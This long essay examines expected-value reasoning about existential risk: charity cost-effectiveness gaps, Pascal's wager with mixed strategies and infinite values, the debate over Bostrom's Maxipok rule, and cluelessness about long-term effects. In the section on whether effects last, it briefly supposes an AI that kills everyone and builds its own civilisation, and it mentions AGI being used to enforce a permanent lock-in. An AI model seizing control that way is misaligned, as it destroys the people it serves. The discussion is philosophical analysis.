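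To illustrate with a made-up figure, suppose that humanity's efforts this century lower the risk by one percentage point in total, and that 1,000 extra people contribute in proportion to their number. They are one in 8 million of a world population of 8 billion, so the safe bet's d is 0.01/8,000,000, or 1.25 × 10^-9. With V at 10^16, that is worth 12.5 million lives, or 12,500 times the direct benefit. Extra people might raise the risk instead, and one percentage point may be far too high, but even if it is a thousand times too high, the indirect effect is still bigger than the direct one.

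This changes the comparison with the pandemic laboratory drastically. If the safe bet has no effect on the risk, the laboratory is 300,000 times better when V is 10^16 and 3 × 10^41 times better when V is 10^52. If the safe bet has a d of 1.25 × 10^-9, the laboratory is about 24 times better in both cases. In general, if B has any effect on the risk at all, the ratio

(d_A V + b_A)/(d_B V + b_B)

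approaches d_A/d_B as V grows. So with a very large V, one action can be astronomically better than another only if its effect on the risk is astronomically larger too.

The laboratory is still the better choice with a 24-fold advantage. But a donor could arrive at that figure by moderately overestimating the laboratory and underestimating the other project, while almost no mistake in the estimates would be large enough to cancel an advantage of 41 orders of magnitude.

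### Why charities may differ less than they seem to

Brian Tomasik (2014), an essayist on altruism and the reduction of suffering, used indirect effects to argue against astronomical comparisons in general. He was responding to effective altruists who said that some charities are thousands of times more cost-effective than others, or that shaping the far future is 10^30 times more important than working on present problems. *Donors vastly underestimate differences in charities' effectiveness* (2020) includes a popular example of a thousandfold difference. Surgery to prevent blindness from trachoma costs less than $50, while training a guide dog costs about $50,000.

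Tomasik suspects that the effects of many charities differ by at most a factor of 10 to 100, and by less than about 5 within one field. He calls a difference of 10^30 "almost impossible" because everything people do now may affect the whole far future, and one action's good and bad effects would have to cancel out with extraordinary precision to end up 10^30 times smaller than another's. His estimates are for what an extra donation achieves, as someone would judge it after years of study, and they exclude charities that hardly anyone takes seriously. They compare only the size of the effects, and he thinks some charities do net harm.

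He first notes that a charity has many effects besides its main one. In his example, charity A scores 1,000 on its main effect and charity B scores 1. On three other effects, A scores 10, 40 and −20, and B scores 0.5, 6.5 and −1. The totals are 1,030 and 7, so A is about 147 times better overall rather than 1,000 times.

That is still a huge gap, and how far it shrinks depends on the size of the side effects. Suppose charity A's main effect is worth 1000, charity B's is worth 1, and both have the same side effects, worth k. The ratio of their total effects is (1000 + k)/(1 + k), which is about 500 when k is 1 and about 92 when k is 10. The side effects must be worth 110 to bring the ratio down to 10, and equal side effects can never bring it down to 1. Side effects that are small compared with charity A's main effect can therefore reduce the ratio a lot and still leave A well ahead.

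A reply on a blog, *Why Charities Might Differ in Effectiveness by Many Orders of Magnitude* (2014), objected that Tomasik was adding effects that may multiply. It describes a simulation in which each charity gets ten scores at random between 0 and 10. When the scores are added, most charities end up near 50. When they are multiplied, charities differ by many orders of magnitude. If total impact is the direct effect D times an indirect factor F, the post argues, then

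E[DF] = E[D] × E[F],

where E stands for the expected value, and a thousandfold difference in direct effects remains a thousandfold difference overall. The post justifies the equation by the linearity of expectations, which is a mistake, because linearity concerns sums. The equation holds only if D and F are uncorrelated, and the conclusion also requires both charities to have the same expected F.

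Tomasik replied in the comments that talents may multiply within an organisation, but that the organisation's effects on the world hardly multiply. Suppose the goodness of the world is the amount of peace times the amount of philosophical progress, each currently 1. No charity can double the amount of peace in the world, so suppose one raises both quantities by a millionth. Goodness rises to 1.000002000001. Nearly all of the gain is the sum of the two separate contributions, and the interaction adds a millionth of a millionth.

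The blogger granted this for the sake of argument but pointed out that side effects can grow with the main effect. A charity that hands out twice as many bednets should also add twice as many years of schooling. Tomasik replied that training, research and publicity do not differ a thousandfold between health charities. Both points seem right, and they concern different side effects. Side effects that grow with a charity's output preserve the gap between charities, while those that come with spending, whatever it buys, narrow it. How much the gap shrinks depends on which kind is larger.

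Tomasik also argues that donors are replaceable. If a charity is outstanding, other people will probably notice and fund it, so an extra donation achieves less than the charity's record suggests. His example is research on controlling advanced artificial intelligence. In 2014 he guessed it received about $1 million a year, which made each extra dollar look immensely valuable. But he expected the subject to become mainstream, after which the early work would be a tiny part of the total. By late 2017 he thought this had largely happened. He admits that the early work may have been valuable because it brought the later funding.

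Replaceability can narrow the gaps between causes only so far. If there is a 99% chance that someone else would have given the money, a donation has about a hundredth of its apparent effect (more, if the other donor then funds something else worthwhile). To reduce a gap of 10^30 to 100, the chance that nobody else would step in has to be one in 10^28, and no market for donations is that efficient. Tomasik expects gaps to last longer where donors have different values, since someone devoted to an art gallery will not move her money to peace research just because it does more good. He finds extraordinary claims slightly more plausible for causes that depend on unusual values, including concern for the far future, because far fewer people work on them. So replaceability reduces the apparent effect of work on existential risk less than that of a well-known health charity, at least while few donors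 care about existential risk.

His argument from cross-fertilisation, the movement of people and ideas between causes, puts a firmer limit on the ratio. If 5% of the people who join cause W later move to cause X, then recruiting someone to W is worth about 5% as much as recruiting someone to X, even if W is useless in itself. X can then be at most about 20 times better. In the comments on the blog post, he applies this to animal charities. If one in 25 of the people a local farm sanctuary approaches later joins a national organisation, and that organisation is at most ten times worse than the best animal charity, then through this route alone the sanctuary is at most 250 times worse than the best.

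Gina, another commenter, was not persuaded. She wrote that without the sanctuary, most of those people might have found a better charity. Tomasik accepted that the effect could be negative, as his own example of Homeopaths Without Borders shows. If 5% of its donors would otherwise have given to a proper health charity such as Oxfam, a donation to the homeopaths could be about 5% as bad as a donation to Oxfam is good. Yet if 5% of its volunteers give up homeopathy and stay in international health, it may do some good. The 5% figure limits how much the two charities' effects differ in size, but it leaves open whether the homeopaths help or harm. In Gina's example, a charity worth −5 and a charity worth +400 differ in size by a factor of only 80, but nobody should be nearly indifferent between them.

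He has two further reasons for doubting huge gaps. First, an idea that seems astonishingly important may be wrong, and if it is right, someone else would probably have thought of it later, so its inventor only makes it arrive sooner. Second, he suggests more speculatively that a choice made now is correlated with the choices of many future people who reason similarly, so even a short-term good deed might have enormous consequences, though he says these might equally be bad.

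Tomasik concedes that expected values can still differ astronomically today. Suppose charity X has an expected value of exactly 0 and charity Y one of 1,000. Further research would almost certainly move X away from zero and so make the ratio finite. But if X is as likely to turn out harmful as helpful, a donor who must give now has no reason to prefer it. Similarly, a donor with no idea whether a bednet programme raises or lowers existential risk may put its expected d very close to zero. She can still prefer the laboratory, but she should expect the astronomical ratio to shrink as she learns more about the bednets.

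Tomasik agrees that people should give to the best charity however many times better it is than the others, but the size of that ratio matters for other decisions. He imagines a fundraiser who can raise either $500 from people who would not otherwise have donated or $600 from people who would have given to other charities. Let m be how many times more good a dollar does at her charity than at theirs. The $500 is then worth 500m, and the $600 is worth 600m − 600 because the other charities lose that money. The two are equal when m is 6. The fundraiser should therefore take the $600 if she thinks her charity is a thousand times better, but look for new donors if she thinks it is five times better.

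### When the prize is infinite

If V is infinite, like the reward in Pascal's wager, this way of comparing actions stops working. Any action with a positive d has an infinite expected value, so they all tie. Subtracting one expected value from another does not help, because infinity minus infinity is undefined. Antony Duff raised this problem for the wager in 1986. Hájek's *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (2003) developed it into an argument that Pascal's conclusion does not follow even if all his premises are true.

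Pascal assumed that only someone who wagers for God has an infinite expectation. Hájek asks us to imagine a person who tosses a fair coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. The expected utility is

(1/2 × ∞) + (1/2 × some finite amount) = ∞,

exactly the same as for wagering outright. A plan like this, which leaves the choice to chance, is called a mixed strategy. It works equally well with a die or a lottery ticket. It even works if she will wager for God only on seeing a meteor pass through a mountain by quantum tunnelling.

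Even without a coin or a die, whatever she does today leaves some chance that she will come to believe in God afterwards, and multiplying that chance by an infinite reward gives infinity again. *Expecting Infinity* (2005), a blog post on the objection, concludes that going to the pub for a beer has infinite expected utility. Hájek argues that devil worship does too, if the worshipper has some chance of ending up a believer. Every act then has the same expected utility, which gives no reason to choose one over another. Unlike the many-gods objection, this objection requires only one god and one infinite reward.

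Doubting Pascal's assumptions does not easily remove the infinite expectations, a problem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Pascal's Revenge. Someone who gives those assumptions a one in a billion chance of all being right still has an infinite expectation from every act, since a billionth of infinity is infinity. If she also gives some chance to an infinitely bad outcome, her expectations become undefined.

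Nobody thinks that these acts are equally good. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey compared an act that gives a 99% chance of heaven with one that gives a 1% chance, and thought that anyone would and should strongly prefer the 99%. George Schlesinger proposed a rule that supports this preference, which is to choose the act with the best chance of the prize when expected values tie. Hájek finds the rule plausible but points out that it is an extra premise that Pascal never stated.

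Monton (2011), in *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager*, tried to defend the wager without any extra rule. Suppose an atheist rolls a die and will believe in God only if it shows a one. If it shows anything else, she faces the same choice again, and if it was rational to roll the first time, it is rational to roll again. With a six-sided die, the chance that she still has not rolled a one after 50 attempts is about 1 in 9,000, and if she could go on forever, she would eventually roll a one with probability 1. Since she can foresee this, Monton thinks she may as well believe now.

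Hájek wrote in a note that a person who loses the coin toss still has an infinite expectation whatever she does next. Monton replied that a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of winning $500 is worth $50 before the draw but nothing once it has lost. He is right about the ticket, and the old plan does lose its value when the die falls the wrong way. But the atheist now has new plans to choose from, and Hájek is right that they all have infinite expected utility if each might lead to belief. Rolling again is then only one of many tied options, and Monton's argument works only if it is required.

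Monton admits part of this. His argument works for people who can decide whether to believe, but he says it gives people who might come to believe without trying no reason to try. He also describes a plan that the argument does not apply to, which is to remain an atheist for 50 years and then believe. That plan has infinite expected utility as long as the person has some chance of living that long, and it involves no failed roll that would make her reconsider.

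The Stanford Encyclopedia also reports an objection by Robertson, who uses larger and larger dice. The first has 4 sides, the next 9, then 16, and so on. The chance of never rolling a one is

3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … = 1/2,

so someone could follow this plan forever and have an even chance of never believing. Easwaran and Monton answered that an idealised person could finish the whole sequence in a moment and would then have to start again. They proved that with uncountably many opportunities, each with some chance of success, she would come to believe with probability 1. Nobody can roll dice that often, as they concede, but they hold that real people should do what the idealised person would end up doing. This is a lot to ask of an atheist who only wanted to toss a coin.

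### Ranking by probability again

A better solution is to change how the calculation represents an infinite good. Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, replaces utilities with relative utilities, which measure how good one outcome is compared with another. For ordinary goods, the utility of A relative to B is

[u(A) − u(Z)] / [u(B) − u(Z)],

where u is an ordinary utility function and Z is an outcome no better than A or B. If Z has utility 0, a good meal 2 and a holiday 10, the meal has a utility of 0.2 relative to the holiday. In other words, the meal is exactly as good as a 20% chance of the holiday with Z otherwise.

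Salvation has infinite utility relative to the meal, again with Z as the alternative, if every gamble between salvation and Z is at least as good as the meal, however small the chance of salvation. The definition uses preferences between gambles, not infinite numbers. Bartha then measures every outcome relative to salvation, the best one, so salvation scores 1 and every earthly outcome scores 0. If God exists with probability q and an act has probability p of leading the person to wager for God, the act scores pq. In the table, q is 1 in 1,000 and the value of p for the pub is invented.

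| Act | Chance of wagering for God | Ordinary expected utility | Expected utility relative to salvation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God outright | 1 | ∞ | 0.001 |
| Toss a coin | 1/2 | ∞ | 0.0005 |
| Roll a six-sided die | 1/6 | ∞ | about 0.00017 |
| Go to the pub | 1 in a million | ∞ | 0.000000001 |

The tie disappears, and the acts rank by their chance of reaching the prize, as Jeffrey and Schlesinger thought they should. *Expecting Infinity* includes its author's comment that if probabilities matter, Pascal's argument never gets started. That doesn't follow, because under Bartha's method any positive q still puts wagering for God above every earthly good, even though p decides between the acts that might lead to the prize.

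Bartha's method starts with a person who already prefers any chance of salvation to any earthly good, and shows that she can hold that preference consistently. It does not give anyone a reason to accept the wager, and Bartha does not claim that it does.

A finite prize does not produce the tie. Hájek describes a version of the wager in which salvation has a finite value, large enough to persuade even the most sceptical person who gives God's existence some real chance. The expected utility of an act then rises with its chance of leading to belief, so wagering outright beats tossing a coin. He notes the irony that a large enough finite reward can make the wager rationally required when an infinite reward cannot. He doubts that Pascal could have accepted this version, because Pascal thought nothing could be better than salvation, and any finite reward could be larger.

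Existential risk has no such theological difficulty, and the same ranking appears there without special mathematics. Dividing an action's expected value, dV + b, by V gives

d + b/V.

With V at 10^16, saving 1,000 lives adds 10^-13 to this score. As V grows, this shrinks towards zero, the score Bartha gives every earthly good. Very large finite stakes and infinite stakes therefore lead to the same rule, which is to choose the action most likely to secure the prize. In both cases, the probabilities have to come from outside the expected-value calculation.

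The problem about the pub also arises in a milder form when the stakes are finite. Suppose that an evening there lowers existential risk by 10^-20, perhaps because of a conversation that someone remembers years later. If V is 10^52, the evening is worth 10^32 lives in expectation. That doesn't settle whether to go, since staying at home to read might be worth 10^33. Likewise, when a charity claims an expected value of 10^32 lives, a donor needs to know how her money would affect the risk if she gave it to someone else.

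## Reducing existential risk compared with other lasting effects

The inequality for comparing two actions assumed that both protect the same future. But an action can help the long term either by making a good future more likely or by making that future better. Maxipok, a rule of thumb that Bostrom recommends, covers only actions that make a good future more likely. Under this rule, people acting for the good of humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. In the notation used so far, they should choose the action with the largest risk reduction d.

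Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against the Maxipok rule from within strong longtermism. MacAskill and Assadi's summary of the paper, *Against Maxipok*, describes a case in which following the rule would do harm. In this case, small terrorist groups may soon be able to kill everyone with advanced biological weapons. Forming a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to 0%, but it would also entrench authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. Anyone who follows Maxipok must favour the world government, although it is the worse option.

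### Existential impact and trajectory impact

The paper splits the value of an action x, compared with a baseline of wasting one's time or money, into two parts:

(P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b).

P_x is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if one does x, and K_x is the expected value of the future if one does x and no such catastrophe happens. P_b and K_b are the same quantities for the baseline. (The subscript b stands for "baseline" and has nothing to do with ordinary benefit.)

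The first part is the action's existential impact. P_x − P_b is the risk reduction d, and K_b is V if a future after a catastrophe counts as zero, so existential impact is then dV. The second part, the action's trajectory impact, is the change in how good a surviving future would be, multiplied by the probability of getting one.

With the world government, P_b is 0.99, P_x is 1 and K_x is 0.95K_b. The sum is

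(1 − 0.99)K_b + 1 × (0.95K_b − K_b) = 0.01K_b − 0.05K_b = −0.04K_b.

The world government therefore reduces the value of the future by 4%, however large that value is. If the risk without it were above 5%, removing that risk would be worth the loss.

When survival is nearly certain, making the future a millionth better is worth as much as lowering existential risk by one in a million. If V is 10^16 lives, each is worth 10 billion lives, which is a hundred times the value of the asteroid survey when d is 10^-8. Nobody knows how to make the whole future a millionth better, but the survey's 10^-8 is also an invented figure.

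The split assigns every catastrophe a value of zero, so it leaves out the benefit of making a catastrophe less bad, for example by reducing the suffering under a permanent tyranny.

### Beckstead's objection and Bostrom's reply

Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, had already objected that the size of the future does not favour reducing existential risk over every other way of shaping it. He called a lasting shift in how the world develops a trajectory change. The United States Constitution is an example, since it could easily have been a different document and is now hard to alter. By contrast, Edison mostly made the light bulb arrive sooner, because someone else would have invented it later. Averting an existential catastrophe would be an extreme trajectory change, but there may be many smaller ones.

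Beckstead found Bostrom's case for ranking existential risk above faster development and everyday benefits fairly plausible. He saw no comparable case for ranking it above other trajectory changes. Extinction is a bigger problem than slightly worse social norms, but how much good a donor can do also depends on how tractable each problem is and how many people already work on it.

In an email reply that Beckstead published with his post, Bostrom wrote that one can always make a principle safer by weakening it, until it becomes "do what is best", which is uninformative. He added that many trajectory changes already count as existential catastrophes, since the term covers getting stuck permanently in a radically worse state. He granted that the concept is less useful if plausible futures range continuously from bad to good. But he noted that extinction is close to all or nothing, and suggested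 that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best path over time.

### Whether futures are either near-worthless or near-best

MacAskill and Assadi turn Bostrom's suggestion into a premise they call Dichotomy. According to this premise, nearly all the probability lies in two clusters of futures, one worth close to nothing and the other worth some very large amount, and no action can produce a future outside them. If so, the only way to improve the future much is to move probability from the bad cluster to the good one, as Maxipok recommends.

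The paper's argument from Dichotomy to Maxipok requires two further assumptions. People must be able to change the probability of catastrophe meaningfully, and differences within a cluster must be very small compared with the gap between the clusters. How small they must be depends on how much one can reduce the risk. If all the good futures lie within 1% of one another in value, that range hardly matters to a government that can cut existential risk by ten percentage points. But a donor who can reduce the risk by at most 1 in 100 million would do better to improve the future by a thousandth of that range, which is worth 1 in 100,000 of V. So a defender of Maxipok also has to show that the differences within a cluster are not much easier to influence than the probability of catastrophe.

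Bostrom supported Dichotomy by arguing that good civilisations tend to become better. MacAskill and Assadi take this to mean that a society good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve 90%, much as a planet's gravity captures any object that comes close enough. They reply that an immortal dictator who controlled the world might learn what is good and not care, or might deliberately avoid moral arguments because he suspected they would change his mind.

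An economic argument makes convergence look more likely. People soon get less satisfaction from spending more on themselves, while the satisfaction they get from doing good may grow in proportion to what they spend. For example, someone whose utility is 1,000 × ln(x) + y, where x is what she spends on herself and y is what she spends on morality, will spend 1,000 on herself and the rest on morality. If she has 2,000, she splits it evenly, but if she has a million, she spends 99.9% of it on morality. In a very rich future, even people with weak moral motives might devote most of their resources to morality.

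*Against Maxipok* objects that some selfish desires do not fade, such as the desire to collect as much of the cosmos as possible. If everyone wants to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. Moral spending can also go to the wrong things, such as endless temples to a favoured god. A commenter on the paper's EA Forum version replied that people who want to do whatever is right, but are unsure what that is, should come to agree as they pool their information. Their futures would then resemble one another even if they agreed on a mistake. This is a good reply for such people, but as the commenter concedes, it does not work for people with fixed causes, because sharing facts won't resolve a disagreement between someone who wants to help chickens and someone who wants to help cows.

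**Bounded value.** Dichotomy might also hold if there is a limit to how good a future can be and most surviving civilisations get close to it. The paper describes a future with 100 billion people alive at any time, all free and wonderfully happy, with little suffering among people or animals. Few would accept a 99.9% risk of painless extinction for a 0.1% chance of an even better future.

However, the comparison depends on how many lives it takes to get close to the limit. Suppose the value of N lives is N/(N + c). If c is 10^12, 10 billion lives (roughly the present population) are worth 1% of the maximum and 10^14 lives are worth 99%, so nearly everything depends on survival. If c is 10^9, the present population already provides 91% of the maximum, so survival can add little. If c is 10^30, a future of 10^14 lives is worth almost nothing, and how far humanity spreads through space matters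 enormously. The lives of ancient people and aliens also affect the calculation if they count towards N, which seems absurd when deciding what to do today. If there are very many aliens, human actions change N so little relative to its size that the curve is almost straight over that range, and the bound hardly affects the comparison.

MacAskill and Assadi think badness has no such limit. They imagine the solar system's resources supporting vast numbers of beings in excruciating pain, and find it plausible that ten times as many such beings would be ten times as bad. Humanity could in principle reach about 10^22 star systems. If one happy solar system is already close to the best possible outcome, a hell that filled all of them would be over 10^22 times as bad as the best future is good. Survival would then be bad in expectation if the chance of that hell were more than about 1 in 10^22,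 and following Maxipok would make the expected outcome worse.

The commenter on the EA Forum doubts that the far future will contain many lives not worth living, because beings who would rather die could usually end their lives. The main exception would be suffering that someone creates to threaten altruists. A cosmic hell may therefore be very unlikely, but its probability would have to be below 1 in 10^22 to be negligible here.

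The third supporting argument allows value to be unlimited and societies to differ. Its premise is that the best use of matter and energy produces at least a thousand times as much value as almost any other likely use. The paper calls the product of that best use "valorium". A future without valorium would then be nearly worthless compared with one that has it.

It is a bad argument for this to say that almost all possible arrangements of matter have no value, because almost none of them are working cars either, yet General Motors reliably makes cars. The answer depends on how future people are likely to use their resources, and there is little evidence about that. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people's perception of light, sound and weight grows only with the logarithm of the stimulus,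 and pleasant feelings may follow the same pattern.

MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to choose between ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and three days of the best possible experience followed by neutral existence for the rest of the ten years. Three days are about 1/1,200 of ten years, so preferring the ten good years implies that the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as the best moments of one's life. Few people can imagine such an experience, though, and humans did not evolve to be as happy as possible. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about whether the preference supports this limit.

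### Divided resources and uncertainty

Even if valorium exists, different groups may control different parts of space. If one group controls 30% of the resources and makes valorium, while the others produce a thousandth as much value per unit of resources, the future has about 30% of the best possible value, so it falls in neither cluster. Giving the first group one more percentage point of the resources raises the value of the future by about 3.3%. If survival is nearly certain, that is worth as much as cutting existential risk by 3.3 percentage points.

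The same EA Forum commenter thinks that dividing space could strengthen the case for Maxipok. With vast numbers of groups, differences between them would average out and the total would be hard to influence, so the main task would be to survive until the division. This holds for efforts to change one group among a million. But a rule for allocating territory, or a change in values before settlement begins, could affect a large share of the groups at once, and averaging would not remove that shared effect.

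The second general argument is that nobody should be confident in Dichotomy. For a donor who thinks Dichotomy is 90% likely to be true, an action that would make the future 1% better if it is false still makes the future 0.1% better in expectation. For most donors, that would be a far larger gain than they could get by paying to reduce existential risk.

A defender of Dichotomy can answer that the 90% matters more if the best futures are much better when Dichotomy is true. MacAskill and Assadi accept that some ways of comparing value between moral theories imply this for valorium. But if a theory on which the best goods are a thousand times better outweighs its rivals, then a theory with a factor of 100,000 outweighs that one, unless we find it at least a hundred times less credible. The same reasoning applies to a theory with a factor of 10 billion. The expected value may grow without limit,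 as in the St Petersburg game, and they take this as a sign that the method gives too much weight to extreme views.

This is in tension with Chappell's defence of the stakes argument, in which a small credence in an enormous future dominates the expected value. One can accept his reasoning and still reject the argument for Dichotomy, because rival population estimates are all measured in lives, whereas rival moral theories have no agreed common unit.

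### Whether other effects last

Maxipok could still be right without Dichotomy if the effects of everything except extinction fade over time. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this would support a different rule, maximising the chance that civilisation of human origin survives. If an artificial intelligence killed everyone and built its own civilisation, that would count as survival under this rule, although the takeover could be an existential catastrophe.

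They also deny that other effects must fade over time. They consider lock-in, where civilisation enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave, at least as likely this century as extinction. One route is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. A ruler could use it to enforce a constitution indefinitely, because a digital enforcer can copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and check itself against the originals. Another is space settlement, since enormous distances may make star systems so easy to defend that whoever gets them first keeps them. Even short-lived power could have lasting effects if a dictator used ten years in office to secure another twenty and developed AGI within that time.

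The EA Forum commenter suspects that even an AGI with fixed values would change as it gathered evidence and came to understand its own concepts differently. The length of a lock-in matters a great deal in the world-government case. If the regime has a 0.001% chance of collapsing in every thousand years, it lasts 100 million years on average. In a future of a billion equally valuable years, a 5% loss for about a tenth of the time reduces the total value by only 0.5%. The world government then gains 1% and loses 0.5%, so Maxipok gives the right answer. The regime would have to last about 200 million years on average for the loss to equal the gain.

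Extinction lasts without anyone maintaining it, but anyone who relies on a lock-in has to defend the claim that it will remain stable. Thorstad demands a similar defense from people who expect a safe future.

### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

The most direct defence of Maxipok in 2026 came from Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, a page of his EA Forum posts. He objects that a rule of thumb can give good answers more or less often than other rules, but cannot be false. The paper tests a much stricter claim, that in the highest-stakes decisions any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best at reducing existential risk. Cotton-Barratt says he might not have accepted this claim even when he broadly believed in Maxipok. Before giving up the rule, he would want proof that better actions exist and practical guidance for finding them.

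He also proposes a weaker version of Dichotomy, on which most lock-ins with predictable long-term effects that move us away from the best outcomes would leave less than 10% of the value the future could otherwise have had. Those lock-ins would themselves be existential catastrophes, so a follower of Maxipok would already be trying to prevent them. If a permanent dictatorship would leave 5% of V, lowering its probability by one percentage point is worth 0.95% of V, and a follower of Maxipok would count that benefit. If it would leave 95%, the same reduction is worth only 0.05% of V, so ignoring it loses little. Maxipok does worst with losses in between. A lock-in that leaves 60% of V may not be drastic enough to count as an existential catastrophe, yet lowering its probability by one point is worth 0.4% of V.

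The world-government case shows that Maxipok cannot be the final test of an action, though Bostrom never claimed it was. Cotton-Barratt is right that the case does not show how often the rule fails. The choice between Maxipok and a broader rule depends on how common moderate, lasting losses are and how well people can predict them, and there is little evidence about either.

MacAskill and Assadi recommend working on "grand challenges", events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%, such as decisions about the rights of digital beings and the ownership of space. Another commenter on the EA Forum replies that Maxipok is easier to coordinate around, because the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent. This is a serious objection to plans for choosing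 a particular future, but a weaker one to the paper's proposals to keep choices open, such as a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, or treaties that lapse unless governments renew them.

A reader of the newsletter version objected that Maxipok assumes we know how to reduce existential risk, even though people disagree about whether to slow AI development. Anyone who wants to improve a lock-in has the same problem, because they have to know which changes would make the future better.

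## Whether an action raises or lowers the risk

A project that aims to reduce existential risk may increase it. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) repeats three examples from the philosopher Simon Friederich. Cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely. Research on new pathogens, meant to prevent pandemics, could help someone build a biological weapon. Warnings about catastrophic risks could show malicious people new ways to do harm. Sign uncertainty means not knowing whether an action raises or lowers the risk, or whether it makes the future better or worse.

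Suppose V is 10^16 lives, and a project has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 40% chance of raising it by as much. Its expected risk reduction is

0.6 × 10^-6 − 0.4 × 10^-6 = 2 × 10^-7,

which is worth 2 × 10^9 lives. If the chance of helping is 49% and the chance of harming is 51%, the expected risk reduction is −2 × 10^-8 and the project is worth −2 × 10^8 lives. A change of 11 percentage points turns a project that saves 2 billion lives in expectation into one that costs 200 million.

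Larger stakes make this worse, because ordinary benefits can no longer make up for a small chance of backfiring. The table shows the project's total expected value, assuming an ordinary benefit of 1,000 lives. The last column shows the chance of helping at which the project is no better or worse than doing nothing.

| V | 60% chance of helping | 49% chance of helping | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
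| 10^10 | 3,000 | 800 | 45% |
| 10^12 | 201,000 | −19,000 | 49.95% |
| 10^16 | about 2 × 10^9 | about −2 × 10^8 | 49.999995% |

If only about as many lives are at stake as there are people today, the project is worth funding even if it is slightly more likely to harm than to help. With 10^16 lives at stake, a donor has to know whether the project is more likely to help or to harm.

An action that is more likely to help than to harm can still have a negative expected value if the possible harm is larger. A 60% chance of lowering the risk by 10^-6 and a 40% chance of raising it by 2 × 10^-6 give an expected value of −2 × 10^9 lives. A small net effect can also be the difference between two larger ones. The pandemic laboratory's d of 3 × 10^-8 might combine a reduction of 10 × 10^-8 from better vaccines with an increase of 7 × 10^-8 from leaks and misuse. If the true increase is 50% larger,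 d is −5 × 10^-9.

Information is very valuable in such cases. A donor who could learn the project's effect in advance would fund it only if it helped. In the 60% case, that plan is worth 6 × 10^9 lives, three times as much as funding the project without knowing its effect.

### The god who rewards unbelief

The many-gods objection to Pascal's wager has the same structure. Diderot's imam offers a rival route to salvation, but the philosopher Michael Martin described a more troublesome rival, a "perverse master" who punishes people who wager for him and rewards people who don't. Let p be the probability of Pascal's God and m the probability of a god who saves only unbelievers. If salvation has a finite value U, the advantage of believing is

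(p − m)U.

If p and m are equal, the two possibilities cancel. If m is larger, unbelief has the higher expected value, by a margin that grows with U. If U is infinite, believing and not believing tie, just as wagering outright ties with tossing a coin to decide whether to wager.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* point out that a rival god who offers only a finite reward can be left out of the calculation, and that the choice is still clear if the rivals all save anyone with the same core belief. In reply to the objection from rival gods, Jeff Jordan argued that picking one god is still better than picking none. But this assumes that unbelief cannot win the prize, and the perverse master rewards unbelief. A donor who decides to fund just any existential-risk project makes a similar assumption, because her choice is better than doing nothing only if such projects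 do more good than harm.

Nobody has evidence for a perverse master beyond being able to imagine him. Friederich's examples, by contrast, rely on mechanisms people can investigate, such as deterrence and laboratory accidents. Evidence can therefore show that the two sides of the calculation are unequal, though it may favour either side.

### Effects that nobody can foresee

James Lenman argued in 2000 that people who judge actions by their consequences face a similar doubt about everything they do, because those consequences continue for as long as history does and nearly all of them are impossible to predict. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) illustrates the problem with a story about Johann Kühberger, a priest in Passau who, as a boy, is supposed to have rescued the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube.

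Much less dramatic acts also have large effects. In an example from Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016), someone helps an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, and some of them will conceive a child that day. The delay almost certainly changes which child they conceive, and so everything that child and its descendants will do.

These effects don't fade with time, because the number of people whose identity depends on the act grows with every generation. They are also unlikely to cancel out. If 10,000 independent effects each make the world one unit better or one unit worse, with equal probability, the total will on average be about 80 units from zero, and this average distance grows with the square root of the number of effects. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping the old lady will turn out better than walking past her.

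Greaves thinks this ignorance makes no difference to expected value. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might walking past, and every such story about helping has an equally plausible counterpart about walking past. If each story deserves the same probability as its counterpart, the unforeseeable effects cancel out, and the two actions differ in expected value only by the benefit to the old lady. Greaves calls this the simple problem of cluelessness and considers it solved.

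Lenman had rejected this solution because it needs a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. This principle can give contradictory probabilities. If you know only that someone will take a book with a single-coloured cover from a shelf, the probability that it is red seems to be 1/2 when the possibilities are red and not red, but 1/10 when you list ten colours. Greaves agrees that the unrestricted principle is false, but thinks that some restricted version must be true. Someone who knows nothing about a coin should surely give heads a probability of 1/2, and doctors rely on similar assumptions when they draw conclusions from medical trials.

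The EA Forum post *Consequentialism and cluelessness* argues that no such principle is needed, because ignorance of the distant future gives us no reason against saving a child. But I think someone would have such a reason if they arbitrarily assigned a 90% probability to the child having a tyrant among their descendants. As Greaves points out, we cannot criticise that arbitrary 90% without something like the principle.

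### Reasons that point both ways

Greaves thinks the serious problem arises when there are specific reasons to expect good long-term effects, specific reasons to expect bad ones, and no clear way to weigh them. She calls this complex cluelessness, and her main example is the bednet charity. Saving children may increase the population, which might be good or bad. Foreign money for health care may reduce the pressure on governments to provide it themselves. The case for thinking the world overpopulated does not mirror the case for thinking it underpopulated, so no plausible principle of indifference requires giving the two equal weight.

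Mogensen cites some studies finding that parents have fewer children when more of them survive, which offsets the nets' effect on population, and others finding that this offsets it only partly. A larger population strains the environment but may also produce more inventions. These effects presumably change the risk of extinction a little, and with stakes as large as Bostrom's, even a tiny change can matter more than the lives the nets save.

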